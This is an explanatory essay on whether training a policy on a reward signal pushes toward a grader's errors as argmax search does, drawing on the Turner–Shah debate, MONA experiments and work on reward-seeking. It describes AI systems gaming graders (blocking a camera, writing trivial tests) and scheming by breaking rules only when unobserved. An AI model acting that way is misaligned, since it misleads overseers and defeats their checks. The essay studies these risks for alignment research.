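# Does training a policy on a reward signal exert the same adversarial pressure as argmax search?

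## Graders, and two ways of optimizing against them

AI developers often rely on a grader, which is any procedure that scores a plan or an output. Examples include a suite of tests for computer code, a human rater, a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and a reward model, a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate a piece of text. Graders are useful because recognising good work is often easier than producing it. But their scores are sometimes wrong, and a system that pushes towards high scores can end up with plans or outputs that the grader scores too highly. Some systems search, comparing many options and taking the one with the highest score. Others learn from the scores during training and may never consult a grader again. AI safety researchers disagree about whether search and training push equally hard towards a grader's errors.

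The usual example in this debate is a company that wants an AI to make as many diamonds as possible. Its engineers write a grader that reads a plan, predicts what would happen and counts the resulting diamonds. The count is about right for most plans. But the grader recognises diamonds by their sparkle, so a plan to fill a warehouse with a million cut-glass beads gets a score of a million. The bead plan is an exploit, meaning an output that the grader scores much higher than its designers would if they had full information. Many authors call such an output an adversarial input to the grader, though it can exist without anyone trying to fool the grader.

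### Argmax search and the optimizer's curse

The most direct way to use the diamond grader is to score every available plan and carry out the one with the highest score. This is called argmax search, after the notation argmax G(p), which means the plan p with the highest score G(p).

Trouble starts even with a grader that has no exploits and is right on average. Suppose every plan on offer would really yield 100 diamonds, and the grader's estimates scatter around 100 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If the engineers pick a plan beforehand and then look at its score, the score is right on average. If they pick the plan because of its score, it isn't, since the winner is probably a plan on which the grader erred upwards. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in 2006 as the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's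 Curse*, reproduces their figures, which come to the following when converted into diamonds:

| Plans compared | Average score of the winner | Diamonds it really yields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 105.6 | 100 |
| 3 | 108.5 | 100 |
| 4 | 110.3 | 100 |
| 10 | 115.4 | 100 |

The blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook passage in which the top score among thirty plans is about 120.

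The proof doesn't depend on the bell curve. The winner's overestimate is its score minus its true yield. No plan yields more than the truly best plan, so this overestimate is at least the winner's score minus the best plan's yield. No plan scores higher than the winner, so that difference is at least the best plan's score minus its own yield. This last difference is the grader's error on one fixed plan, which averages zero, so the winner's overestimate averages zero or more.

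Ordinary noise makes argmax search overestimate the plan it picks, but not to an absurd degree. In the table, every plan yields 100 diamonds, so the engineers expect too many but lose none by their choice. If the three plans would instead yield 90, 100 and 110 diamonds, the average overestimate drops from 8.5 to 5.4, and argmax search picks the truly best plan 73% of the time. Those figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their own paper, which had put the overestimate at only 2.2. Even with a million equal plans and bell-shaped errors, the winner's estimate would be only about 49 diamonds too high.

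The result changes when a few of the grader's errors are enormous. Suppose one plan in a million is the bead warehouse. Someone who compares thirty plans drawn at random has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of drawing it. A search over all plans is certain to find it, and will choose it because no honest plan scores anywhere near a million. Here considering more options makes the outcome worse, and there are very many options because the number of possible plans multiplies with every step an agent can take.

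Smith and Winkler proposed treating each score as noisy evidence, combining it with a prior estimate of what plans usually yield, and ranking the plans by the result. This rule discounts a score of a million because the prior makes it implausible. But the protection depends on the quality of the prior and the assumed size of the errors, and a wide enough search will find any flaws in them.

### The argument against grader-optimizers

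The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker built on the curse in 2022. They argued that nobody will write a grader that holds up against every plan a very capable agent can think of, so designers should not build grader-optimizers. A grader-optimizer is an agent whose main aim is a high score from the grader, whatever the score was meant to measure.

Turner and Baker give the example of a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. In one version, she makes him care about doing things that she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, and he is the "evaluation-child." In the other, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well, and he is the "value-child." At first, nobody can tell the two apart. Then the evaluation-child, who chooses plans by consulting a mental model of his mother, notices her crush on the gym teacher. Plans that put him near the gym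 teacher get slightly better ratings, so he works a little less and spends a little more time around the gym. Once he is much cleverer, he studies the model as a programmer studies code and finds that a certain scribble on a blackboard, with his head cocked at a certain angle, gets a rating of ten million, while a good day's work gets eight or nine. The value-child may be just as clever, but he has no reason to look for the scribble, because scribbling isn't hard work.

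Turner conceded in a follow-up that the value-child can also be fooled, for instance by someone who controls what he sees. The difference is that the value-child doesn't search for ways to fool himself.

Turner and Baker object to building a smarter grader as a solution, arguing that checking a plan is no longer easier than inventing one once the inventor knows how the checker works and tailors the plan to it. They also observe that the problem seems no easier for simple goals, such as petting dogs or moving a single strawberry, than for complicated ones, and they take this as a sign that the design is at fault, not the goal. Turner estimated about a 95% chance that nobody will train a grader secure against an agent of its own level, and about a 90% chance even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the agent. These are personal estimates, supported mostly by examples and thought experiments.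 Some readers replied that searching for high-scoring plans may be too useful for developers to give up.

The argument applies only to agents whose goal is to score well with a grader. A person who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimizer, because the person isn't trying to score well on "sounds fun". The grader doesn't have to be a physical thing that the agent could break into, and could instead be the question of how highly Albert Einstein would rate the plan. Turner and Baker say explicitly that their argument concerns how the trained agent makes decisions, and that using a grader to train an agent is a separate matter. Their argument does not rule out, for example, using a grader to instil a real concern for diamonds.

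Critics dispute this last exemption. When a reader asked how the mother could get a value-child, Turner's suggestions included praise and sweets when the child works hard. But these are rewards, and the mother giving them still has the crush on the gym teacher that skews her judgment. The critics say that training on a flawed grader favours behaviour that fools the grader, even if the agent has no wish to fool anyone.

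### What training does with a score

A policy is a trained system that assigns a probability to each possible action or output in each situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every reply it could write to a given prompt. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

Policy-gradient methods, a family of training algorithms, adjust those numbers by trial and error. The policy produces an output at random according to its current probabilities, the grader scores it, and the algorithm shifts the parameters to make well-scored outputs more probable. In this role the scores are called a reward signal. In the basic form that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, one update reads:

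θ ← θ + α · (R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

θ stands for the parameters, x for the prompt and y for the output the policy produced. π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gave to y. ∇ log π(y | x) is the gradient of the logarithm of that probability, which is the direction to move the parameters to make y more probable fastest. R is the grader's score for y. The baseline b is a typical score for the same prompt, often the average over the other outputs in the batch, so R − b measures how much better than usual this output did. If R − b is negative, the update makes y less probable. Subtracting b leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates less noisy. The learning rate α is a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

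Suppose the policy writes four diamond plans. Three are honest and score 96, 100 and 104. The fourth makes 90 diamonds, adds 90 glass beads and scores 180. Each plan's weight in the update is its score minus the average of the other three, so the bead plan gets a weight of +80. Its high score also raises the average that each honest plan is compared with, so all three honest plans get negative weights, between −21 and −32. The update makes beads more probable and honest plans less probable, whether or not the policy has any concept of a grader.

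Now suppose none of the four plans contains beads. The bead plan's score then doesn't enter the update. Its probability may still drift a little, since all outputs share the same parameters, but its score does nothing to raise it. The algorithm never lists the possible plans or looks for the best one. But it repeats the step, often over thousands or millions of batches, and each batch comes from the policy that the earlier updates produced.

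### Best-of-n and KL divergence

Best-of-n is a simpler procedure that falls between searching all outputs and training on samples. It draws n outputs from a model whose parameters stay fixed, and keeps the one the grader scores highest. This is argmax search over only those n outputs.

Best-of-n can choose only from its shortlist of n samples. If the model proposes the bead warehouse once in a million tries, a shortlist of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of including it. With n at a million the chance is about 63%, and as n grows further the procedure approaches an argmax over everything the model could write. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, treats best-of-n and policy-gradient training as the two usual ways of optimizing against a reward model, so comparing the two is a natural way to compare search with training.

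To compare them, researchers generally use the KL divergence to measure how far each has moved from the starting model. It is the average of the logarithm of q/p over outputs drawn from the new model, where p and q are the probabilities that the starting model and the new model assign to an output. It is zero if the two models behave identically and large if the new model often writes things that the starting model almost never wrote. If the starting model gave an answer one time in a million and the new model always gives it, the KL divergence is 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the score during training to keep the policy near its starting point, but Lambert reports that many who train models to reason have switched this penalty off.

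Much of the literature computes the KL divergence for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is only an upper bound. In its counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n soon returns the good one nearly every time, and the true divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when n is not too large and every individual output is improbable, as is generally true of long texts.

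The KL divergence can also stay small when an exploit becomes much more common, because it is an average over everything the policy does. If training raises the bead warehouse from one answer in a million to one in a hundred and leaves the other answers in the same proportions to each other, the exploit becomes ten thousand times more common, but the KL divergence is about 0.08.

### Direction, reach and strength

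"The same adversarial pressure" can mean several things, and an argument that establishes one of them may leave the others open.

A process's direction is whether it favours exploits over honest outputs when both are available. Argmax search, best-of-n and the policy-gradient update in the four-plan example all favour exploits. If the critics claimed only that the direction is the same, the formula would be enough to prove them right.

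A process's reach is the set of exploits it can find. Argmax search can find all of them, however strange, and best-of-n can find those that the model is likely to write within n attempts. The reach of policy-gradient training is less obvious. Training begins with what the starting model writes, but a policy that has learned to add 90 beads will more often try adding 100, so training may reach a plan that the starting model would almost never have produced. It may also never find an exploit if every path to it passes through plans that score badly.

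Optimization processes also differ in strength, meaning how far they shift behaviour towards the exploits they find. Argmax search returns only the highest-scoring candidate. Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any given output by at most n. Training has no such fixed limit, and its strength depends on the number and size of the updates and on any penalty that limits how much the policy changes.

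A training process can push hard towards exploits and still produce a policy that isn't trying to please the grader, or perhaps isn't trying to do anything. Imagine a third child, whose mother praised him on several afternoons when he happened to be near the gym. Unlike the evaluation-child, he now goes there out of habit, without thinking about how she rates him. Her praise caused this behaviour, which exploits a flaw in her judgement. If she got over the gym teacher, the evaluation-child would change his plans the day he heard, but the third child would keep going to the gym until new praise or scolding changed his habit.

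### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

The usual vocabulary blurs this line between behaviour and motive. Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, now commonly means scoring well by unintended means, such as writing the expected answers to a set of tests directly into a program. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 examples. In one, engineers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over. In another, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that human raters thought it had succeeded. Both examples describe behaviour, and the flipped block doesn't show whether the arm's policy contained any representation of reward.

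Reward-seeking is a claim about motive. A reward-seeking policy chooses actions because they bring reward, even if that leaves the task undone.

Dario Amodei and colleagues, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), used "reward hacking" for both. Their examples include a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and closes its eyes, and one that pours bleach down the drain because its designers measured cleaning by how much bleach it used. The term also covers an agent that tampers with the sensor counting its score, which they call wireheading. They attribute a motive to the learning system, saying it "would like to find any way it can" to exploit its reward.

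Later authors have drawn distinctions within the term, though not between behaviour and motive. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, distinguishes interfering with the reward process from gaming the reward function. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) counts wireheading as a subset of reward hacking but treats it separately, because the remedy for ordinary hacking is a better-specified reward, whereas wireheading calls for a design in which the agent cannot control its own reward signal.

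Both distinctions depend on what the agent interferes with, not why. Turner returned to the agent's reasons in a later essay on reward hacking. A policy might tamper with a sensor merely out of habit, because tampering was rewarded in training. But a reward-seeking policy might work honestly for years under a grader it couldn't fool, since that would be how it got reward.

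## The case that gradient training exerts the same pressure

Turner and Baker left training out of their argument, and their critics think it has the same problem they described. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind and one of the most persistent critics, agreed that an agent which searches all plans for the highest score will find its grader's errors. But he didn't accept that designers should therefore build some other kind of agent, because they would have to train that agent too, and the human judgement behind the training would also be fallible.

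### Shah's argument from selection

Shah begins by pointing out that a useful AI has to act on unusually good plans. Nearly all possible plans for making diamonds produce none, so if an AI reliably makes diamonds, something has selected its plans very strongly. The selection might come from a search the agent runs or from habits it learned in training, and the argument is the same either way.

Selection needs a target, and in nearly every proposal that Shah thinks could help, the target comes from people. These people know something about which outcomes are good, and that knowledge influences which plans the AI carries out. This is true of both the evaluation-child and Turner and Baker's value-child. The latter doesn't consult his mother's judgement when he plans, but he got his love of hard work from her, and it determines what he does.

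Human judgement contains errors, though, and so do the methods for passing it on to an AI. The selection then favours something slightly different from what people wanted, and strong selection turns a slight difference into a bad outcome. A grader-optimizer carries out plans that its grader overrates, while an agent with its own values ends up with values that are a little off. Shah imagines an "almost-value-child" who has learned to value challenging things that require hard work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. His mother doesn't get what she wanted, even though nobody has fooled anybody.

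Shah objects that Turner and Baker counted the danger of a tricked grader but left out the danger of badly instilled values. He grants that an agent with exactly the right values would be safe, but so would an agent with a perfect overseer, and he thinks both are unrealistic. He also responds to the point that realistic agents compare two or three plans, not all of them. Training influences which plans an agent thinks of, so if it has taught the agent to think of plans that the grader overrates, comparing only a few doesn't remove the danger.

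### The picture of diamonds

Shah's main example is an agent that developers are training to make diamonds. The agent puts a picture of diamonds in front of its camera. The overseer, who sees only what the camera sees, mistakes the picture for real diamonds and gives a reward. The update then makes similar plans more likely, even if the agent hit on the picture by accident. The developers are, in Shah's words, "accidentally building a diamond-picture-maximizer".

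In a variant, the agent makes real diamonds, and the overseer rightly rewards it. But the agent made them because it thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", and the reward strengthens that thought. Much later, when the agent is far more capable, it covers the universe in clear quartz. This variant is weaker evidence that training and search exert the same pressure, because the grader scored every output correctly and training only failed to distinguish between two reasons for making diamonds, whereas in the picture case the reward favours the wrong thing.

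Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. He thinks of a value as a collection of influences on decisions, many of which an agent could lose without disaster. Someone with an odd impulse that took over whenever he saw a certain QR code would probably lead much the same life as before. Shah answered that he meant a different kind of error. Removing one piece of a concern for diamonds may do little damage, but an agent that has learned to want pictures will put all its planning ability into getting them.

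They also discussed what a grader can see. A grader that reads only a finished plan, such as "synthesize this DNA sequence and release it in a pond", may be unable to tell what the sequence does. An agent that judges its own plans has an advantage because it knows why it chose the sequence. Shah agreed, but pointed out that developers have the same problem during training, when they reward the picture because they don't know it is a picture. He therefore wants the grader to be robust during training, whichever kind of agent training produces.

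Shah and his colleagues later built small environments in which this happens (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025, *MONA*). In one, a simple agent in a grid world was supposed to score with one block. Ordinary reinforcement learning (training on reward) taught it to block the camera that its reward depended on and then score twice. In another, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. The model learned to write tests that all had the same right answer, so that a trivial program would pass. Over ten training runs, its measured score became high, but its score on good tests it had never seen was low.

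The researchers then trained the model differently, rewarding each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expected it to be. The model's measured score was lower, but its code did much better on the unseen tests. So the model had learned to write bad tests because the first training method passed reward back to earlier steps. Since the researchers designed these environments to contain an exploit that was easy to find, we can't infer from the results how often ordinary tasks contain one. Farquhar and colleagues expect the general problem to grow as training methods get better at exploring and optimizing, because the policies that score highest under a flawed reward tend not to do quite what the designers wanted.

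### Conflict and selection without intent

Turner also objected that the parts of a grader-optimizer work against each other. One part tries to trick the grader, which has to resist being tricked. An agent that simply wants diamonds has no such conflict.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI built on the principles of the human brain might behave, replied that the conflict remains when an agent has its own values, but is easy to overlook because it is now with the programmer, who is outside the system. Suppose the programmer wants diamonds. A grader-optimizer pursues diamonds as the grader understands them, while an agent with its own values pursues diamonds as the agent understands them. Either understanding may differ from the programmer's. If the agent with its own values finds a case where they differ, it will think it has found a brilliant new way to make diamonds, but the programmer will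 consider it an exploit.

Turner answered, as he had with the value-child, that such an agent tries not to fool itself. Shah wasn't convinced. He described an AI that runs diamond factories and thinks of a cheaper process that leaves some impurities in the stones. The AI has to decide whether the product still counts as diamond, and it would judge that by its own concept of a diamond. If training got the concept wrong, even very careful thought won't necessarily bring it back to what the designers meant. Turner later attributed his disagreement with Byrnes to his own unclear writing and tightened his definition of a grader-optimizer. The new definition clarifies which agents he was criticising, but an agent's concepts can still differ from its designers'.

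The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2020 that a selection process can reward behavior that exploits its loopholes even when nobody is trying to exploit them. He imagined a large company that chooses its managers through exercises and tests. The tests have loopholes, and after a few years the top scorers are the people who game the rules. Suppose the company could respond by hiring only honest candidates, who never game the rules even unconsciously. Their habits would still differ, and some habits would happen to fit the loopholes, so the company would go on promoting people who have them.

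Training selects a policy's parameters in much the same way. Even if developers could exclude every policy that cheats on purpose, training would still favour policies that do the same things by accident. Wentworth concluded that developers should repair the selection rule. One reader compared this to fixing buggy software by writing correct software, and Wentworth accepted the criticism. He kept the narrower claim that a process that rewards bad behaviour in a schemer will reward the same behaviour in a policy that isn't scheming.

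He also conceded that training, unlike argmax search, doesn't examine every possible setting of the parameters. Getting rid of deliberate cheating would therefore help a great deal if most of the cheating policies that training is likely to reach cheat on purpose, or if accidental cheats tend to be mild.

### Helpers that supply the training signal

Developers increasingly use one AI system to train or check another. FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit, asked when the system under training is likely to exploit its helper. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), its researchers rated several methods by the system's ability to exploit the helper and its incentive to do so:

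| Use of the helper | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, where AI helps people judge AI | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitating a model that consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

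These are the researchers' estimates, not measurements. In the two high-risk methods, the helper provides the reward signal, so training rewards the system for fooling it. Imitation is safer because it only trains the system to match a set of examples, but it also stops at about human level. An auditing tool supplies no reward, but it can still create some pressure. If developers abandon a training run or change its settings whenever the tool flags a problem, they are selecting for systems that pass its checks.

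FAR AI's researchers add that the optimization process itself may be the adversary, even if the system it produces has no goal of exploiting anything. They think such a process can still do harm, because many algorithms for generating adversarial inputs are far simpler than the networks they fool.

### What it takes for training to fool a grader

All these arguments support the conclusion that training on a flawed grader produces behaviour that fools it. Further premises are needed to conclude that training produces agents which want to fool the grader. Even the conclusion about behaviour depends on exploits turning up in training batches. The update favours those that do, but how often this happens and how much effect it has are empirical questions.

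Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy tries it, which weighs against the critics' argument. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris say in their 2025 essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that many current models probably finish training without various kinds of reward hacking that would have raised their scores, because they never tried them.

Training also has to last long enough for an exploit to spread from a few outputs to many, while the grader stays fixed or improves more slowly than the policy finds the grader's errors. Human raters can check the policy's current outputs and correct the reward model. FAR AI's researchers consider this a real but partial defence, since reward models updated this way have still given high scores to gibberish. One reader of their essay objected that a reward model only has to be right about what the current policy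 tends to write. The reply was that this may take far too many corrections. The number could grow exponentially if people have to correct most exploits one by one, though it would be far smaller if the model generalizes well from each correction. How well it generalizes depends on the reward model and can't be determined from the policy-gradient formula.

### From fooling the grader to wanting to

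Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, defended the stronger conclusion in a reply to Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target". Turner had argued that reward strengthens whatever thinking came before it and doesn't, by default, produce an agent that aims at reward.

Christiano's argument is that developers use gradient descent to find policies that get a lot of reward. If a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing the actions it expects to bring reward will tend to outscore a policy of trying to complete the task. So he expects training to select the reward-seeking policy over time. Researchers call the quantity that gradient descent reduces the loss, and in this setting more reward roughly means a lower loss. When we ask whether gradient descent will learn model A or model B, Christiano says, a lower loss for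 A is a strong reason to expect A. He granted that this isn't a theorem, that gradient descent doesn't find the best possible policy, and that trained policies probably aren't purely optimizing anything. But he thought that anyone who expects B should be able to name the particular way in which gradient descent falls short. (Turner and Shah argued separately about how closely gradient descent approximates a search for the lowest loss.)

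In the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Ajeya Cotra argues that expecting a powerful model not to "play the training game", or do whatever earns the most reward in training, means claiming to know of a specific, consistent flaw in gradient descent. Before relying on such a flaw, she would want to see researchers correctly predict flaws of this kind many times. For example, they might predict that a model will learn to seek purple objects because that goal is more natural for gradient descent to find.

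One objection is that training can't reward a way of thinking that never occurs. Christiano answered that reward and task completion differ slightly even when everything goes as intended, so the policy doesn't have to discover anything exotic. Suppose that working out what the rater wants to hear earns one extra point on every answer, and that hijacking the scoring computer would earn an extra million points but the policy tries it only once in a million answers. Each adds one point per answer on average. Yet in a run of 10,000 answers, there is only about a 1% chance that the hijacking will ever occur, while thinking about the rater earns its point every time. Limited exploration therefore gives little protection against reward-seeking if reward and task usually differ in small, frequent ways, but it could give a lot if they differ only in rare, extreme cases.

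Byrnes had a mixed view in that discussion, and would have softened Turner's claim to say that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward. By 2025 he was arguing, in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, that rewards based only on outward behaviour will eventually produce agents that misbehave whenever they can get away with it. He says a penalty for lying and stealing looks the same in training as a penalty for getting caught. Suppose an undetected violation earns 10 points, a detected one loses 50, and the overseer detects nine in ten. Always breaking the rules averages −44 points, always obeying them averages zero, and breaking them only in the one case in ten that the overseer will miss averages +1. So a policy that can tell the cases apart does best by breaking the rules only when it won't be caught. Byrnes expects the same result if a learned classifier replaces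 the human overseer, and thinks the classifier might be even easier to fool.

Developers could set traps, offering the AI fake chances to misbehave and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes suggests that such an AI would still take a real chance, just as a prisoner punished for several failed escapes would still leave if a riot killed the guards and left the front door open. But the prisoner wanted freedom before he was imprisoned, and the dispute is over whether training gives an AI any comparable wish. Byrnes says his argument isn't airtight, because reinforcement learning doesn't generally find the best policy. He also limits it to AI that gets most of its competence from reinforcement learning, which he didn't think was true of the language models of the time.

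If other motives achieve a lower loss than the intended one, that is a better reason to expect training to move a policy away from the intended motive than to expect any particular motive to replace it. Mallen and Shlegeris consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. Some of the tests are wrong, so an agent that only wants to write correct code will fail them and lose points. A reward-seeker will pass them, as will an agent that behaves well in training to gain power in the distant future, or one with a set of habits such as hardcoding the answers to broken tests and flattering the reward model. All three can earn the maximum reward, so the loss gives no reason to expect one over another. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also favour similar motives, such as wanting whatever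 will keep one's present tendencies in use after training.

The difference matters after training. Mallen points out in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) that a capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward as they became available. An agent with habits that suited its training tasks probably wouldn't pursue new strategies competently.

So the stronger conclusion needs all the premises of the weaker one, plus at least two more. First, the policy must be able to represent reward, or the grader, and act on its beliefs about it. Second, aiming at reward must have some advantage over a set of habits that scores equally well. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that this advantage might come from unfamiliar training tasks. An agent that relies on habits may have none that fits such a task, while a reward-seeker can work out what to do, so the updates strengthen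 reward-seeking. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one habit for each may be enough, and habits are faster than reasoning about reward. These premises are empirical too, and researchers have begun to test them by training models on rewards that are easy to game.

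## The case that training shapes behaviour only locally

Christiano starts at the end of training and asks which policy would have the lowest loss. Turner, along with Quintin Pope and Charles Foster, who share much of his view, starts with a single update and asks what it changes. An update adjusts the computations that produced the outputs in one batch, so the grader's errors about other outputs don't affect that update.

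### Loss as a chisel

*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (Turner, 2022) compares a loss function to a chisel. Each blow removes a little stone where it lands, and many blows produce a statue. The chisel doesn't have to look like the statue, and the sculptor can throw it away at the end. Similarly, each score changes the network a little, and the developers keep the network, not the scores. Turner therefore thinks designers should ask what kind of network a particular series of rewards will produce, and that it is a mistake to ask whether a reward function describes what they want.

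Animal trainers already work like this. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. "Lifted paws are good" is a wrong description of the trainer's goal, but rewarding them works as a step in training because a dog that often lifts its paws is closer to standing.

What a reward strengthens also depends on what the agent was thinking beforehand. Turner gives the example of going out for pizza with friends. If you went because you thought the shop was nearby and seeing your friends would be fun, the pleasure of the first bite makes those thoughts more likely next time. If you went because you were thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the same pleasure makes you a little more interested in reward. In 2022 Turner expected thoughts of reward to be rare early in training, though he has since changed his mind about language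 models.

Turner also describes an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever the AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each press causes an update that strengthens whatever in the AI recognises rubbish and steers it towards the bin. Later the AI learns that the button causes the updates. It could seize the button, but Turner sees no reason why it would, since no past update strengthened a decision to go for the button.

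Foster, whom Turner quotes, has a related doubt about explaining an agent's choices as an inner agent consulting an inner grader. This leaves unexplained how the inner agent decides what to do with the grader's answers. At some point the explanation must reach a mechanism that isn't an agent, and Foster asks why we shouldn't describe the whole agent as that kind of mechanism from the start.

None of this makes training safe, and one of Turner's examples shows how a reasonable score can do harm. Suppose an AI cares about people, and its overseers test it with a fake scenario in which someone is dying outside the lab. The AI goes out to help without permission. The overseers penalise it to discourage escapes, but the update weakens the concern for others that made it leave. One reader accepted the chisel account but drew a gloomier conclusion than Turner did, arguing that if the loss function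 doesn't directly determine what an AI ends up wanting, designers have even less control over the result. Turner does regard predicting how rewards turn into values as the main unsolved problem.

Shah agrees that the chisel account is more accurate than the usual summary, that training finds policies which get a lot of reward. He compares the chisel account to quantum mechanics and the summary to Newtonian mechanics, which is less exact but easier to use. Turner accepts the summary for chess, where winning is easy to define and check, but doubts that it suits more general AI. They disagree about when the summary gives wrong answers.

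### Scores for things that never happen

In the policy-gradient formula, the score is only a multiplier that sets the size and sign of the step. The policy's output determines which parameters the step moves, and in what proportions. Pope therefore calls reward a measure of update strength. He thinks a policy's past behaviour is better evidence of what it has learned than its reward function is.

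Pope cites an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse kept going to the upper right. Judged by the reward function, it had learned the wrong thing, because the updates had strengthened going to the upper right.

Pope is right about a single update. Over many updates, the reward has more influence than the word "multiplier" suggests, because the grader's earlier scores change what the policy tries next.

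Still, some exploits are too far from anything the policy does for training to find them. Turner gives the example of AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft II, and a hypothetical glitch that would give it a million points of reward for a sequence of 300 precise actions. A search over all sequences would find this one, but AlphaStar almost certainly wouldn't, so training would never reinforce it.

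Turner suspects that even unlimited training might not be enough for the policy to hit the glitch, because it settles into the strategies it has practised and tries fewer odd ones. He hadn't checked the mathematics, but he would be right in some cases. Suppose the chance of hitting the glitch is one in a thousand in the first batch and falls by 1% with every batch after that. Those chances add up to 0.1, so the probability of ever hitting the glitch stays below 10%, however long training lasts.

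Some learning algorithms are guaranteed to find the best policy. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table estimating how good each possible state is, and repeatedly updates every entry from its neighbours. Turner imagines an enormously rewarding drug on the other side of the world. The high estimate spreads back through the table, one state at a time, until setting off to get the drug looks like the best action at home. Like argmax search, value iteration can find such distant rewards because it covers every state, including those the agent has never visited.

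An agent that learns only from experience would have to try everything to get a comparable guarantee. Turner points out that an AI that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself, so nobody will train a capable AI that way. The theorems that make reward look like the inevitable target of learning therefore assume exhaustive exploration, which real training doesn't do.

### What evolution selected for

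Turner thinks the argument from selection proves too much. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how well an organism passes on its genes through its offspring and other relatives. It produced humans, who mostly don't try to maximize their fitness and often use contraception. So selecting for something doesn't always produce agents that pursue it.

He adds that selecting for reward also selects for everything that always accompanies it. Suppose an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Then training equally favours agents that want reward, agents that want to reach the goal and agents that want red things. This holds only if the three always occur together, and Christiano expects reward and the intended task to differ slightly most of the time.

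Christiano also doubts that we can learn much from the evolutionary analogy. He notes that people have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and he expects that further selection would make it stronger. He agrees that human minds fall short of what would be best for their genes in many ways, but we can't infer from this which shortcomings to expect from gradient descent. Commenters also disagreed about how similar evolution and gradient descent are. One argued that mutation and selection amount to a small gradient step under simplifying assumptions, and another replied that the two processes have little in common beyond searching locally and involving randomness.

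Turner himself calls the analogy "relatively loose" and prefers evidence from single lifetimes. For instance, human brains have circuits that reward us for eating sugar, and he thinks these circuits shape our values without becoming what we value. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't trying to activate his reward circuits. Christiano replied that a lot goes on in the brain besides reinforcement learning. He thinks the details of people's fear of death, or their wish for their children to succeed, don't fit the theory that all desires come from learning on an internal reward.

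Turner also retells the case of a woman whose doctors put an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain. She controlled the current herself and found it intensely pleasurable. Over the next two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected her hygiene and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. Turner takes this as a sign of how lucky we are that people don't usually pursue reward for its own sake. But it also supports his critics, since the woman had ordinary values until she found a direct route to reward.

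Evolution is a good counterexample to the claim that selection always produces agents that want what it selected for, but it is much weaker evidence about how those agents behave. A cuckoo chick has no concept of fitness, but it gets its food by exploiting the parental instincts of another species, and evolution favoured cuckoos that did this well.

### Distillation and the lowest loss

Christiano considers a lower loss a strong reason to expect training to produce one model rather than another. Turner objects that gradient descent doesn't reliably reach the lowest loss a network is capable of. His main evidence is distillation, in which developers train a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher".

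If training a small network directly always found the parameters with the lowest loss, no other method could produce a network of the same size with a lower loss on the same data. But Turner says distillation does this. Pope pointed him to an appendix in DeepMind's paper on its language model Gopher, which compares a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained directly with one of the same size distilled from a 7.1-billion-parameter model.

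Much of the other evidence concerns accuracy on new examples rather than training loss. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) reports that distillation often makes a student more accurate than training it directly on labelled data. But a network can be more accurate on new examples while having a higher loss on its training data, so this doesn't prove that direct training missed the lowest loss. Better evidence is that students often fail to match their teachers even when they are large enough to do so perfectly, and that difficulties in optimization are a key reason.

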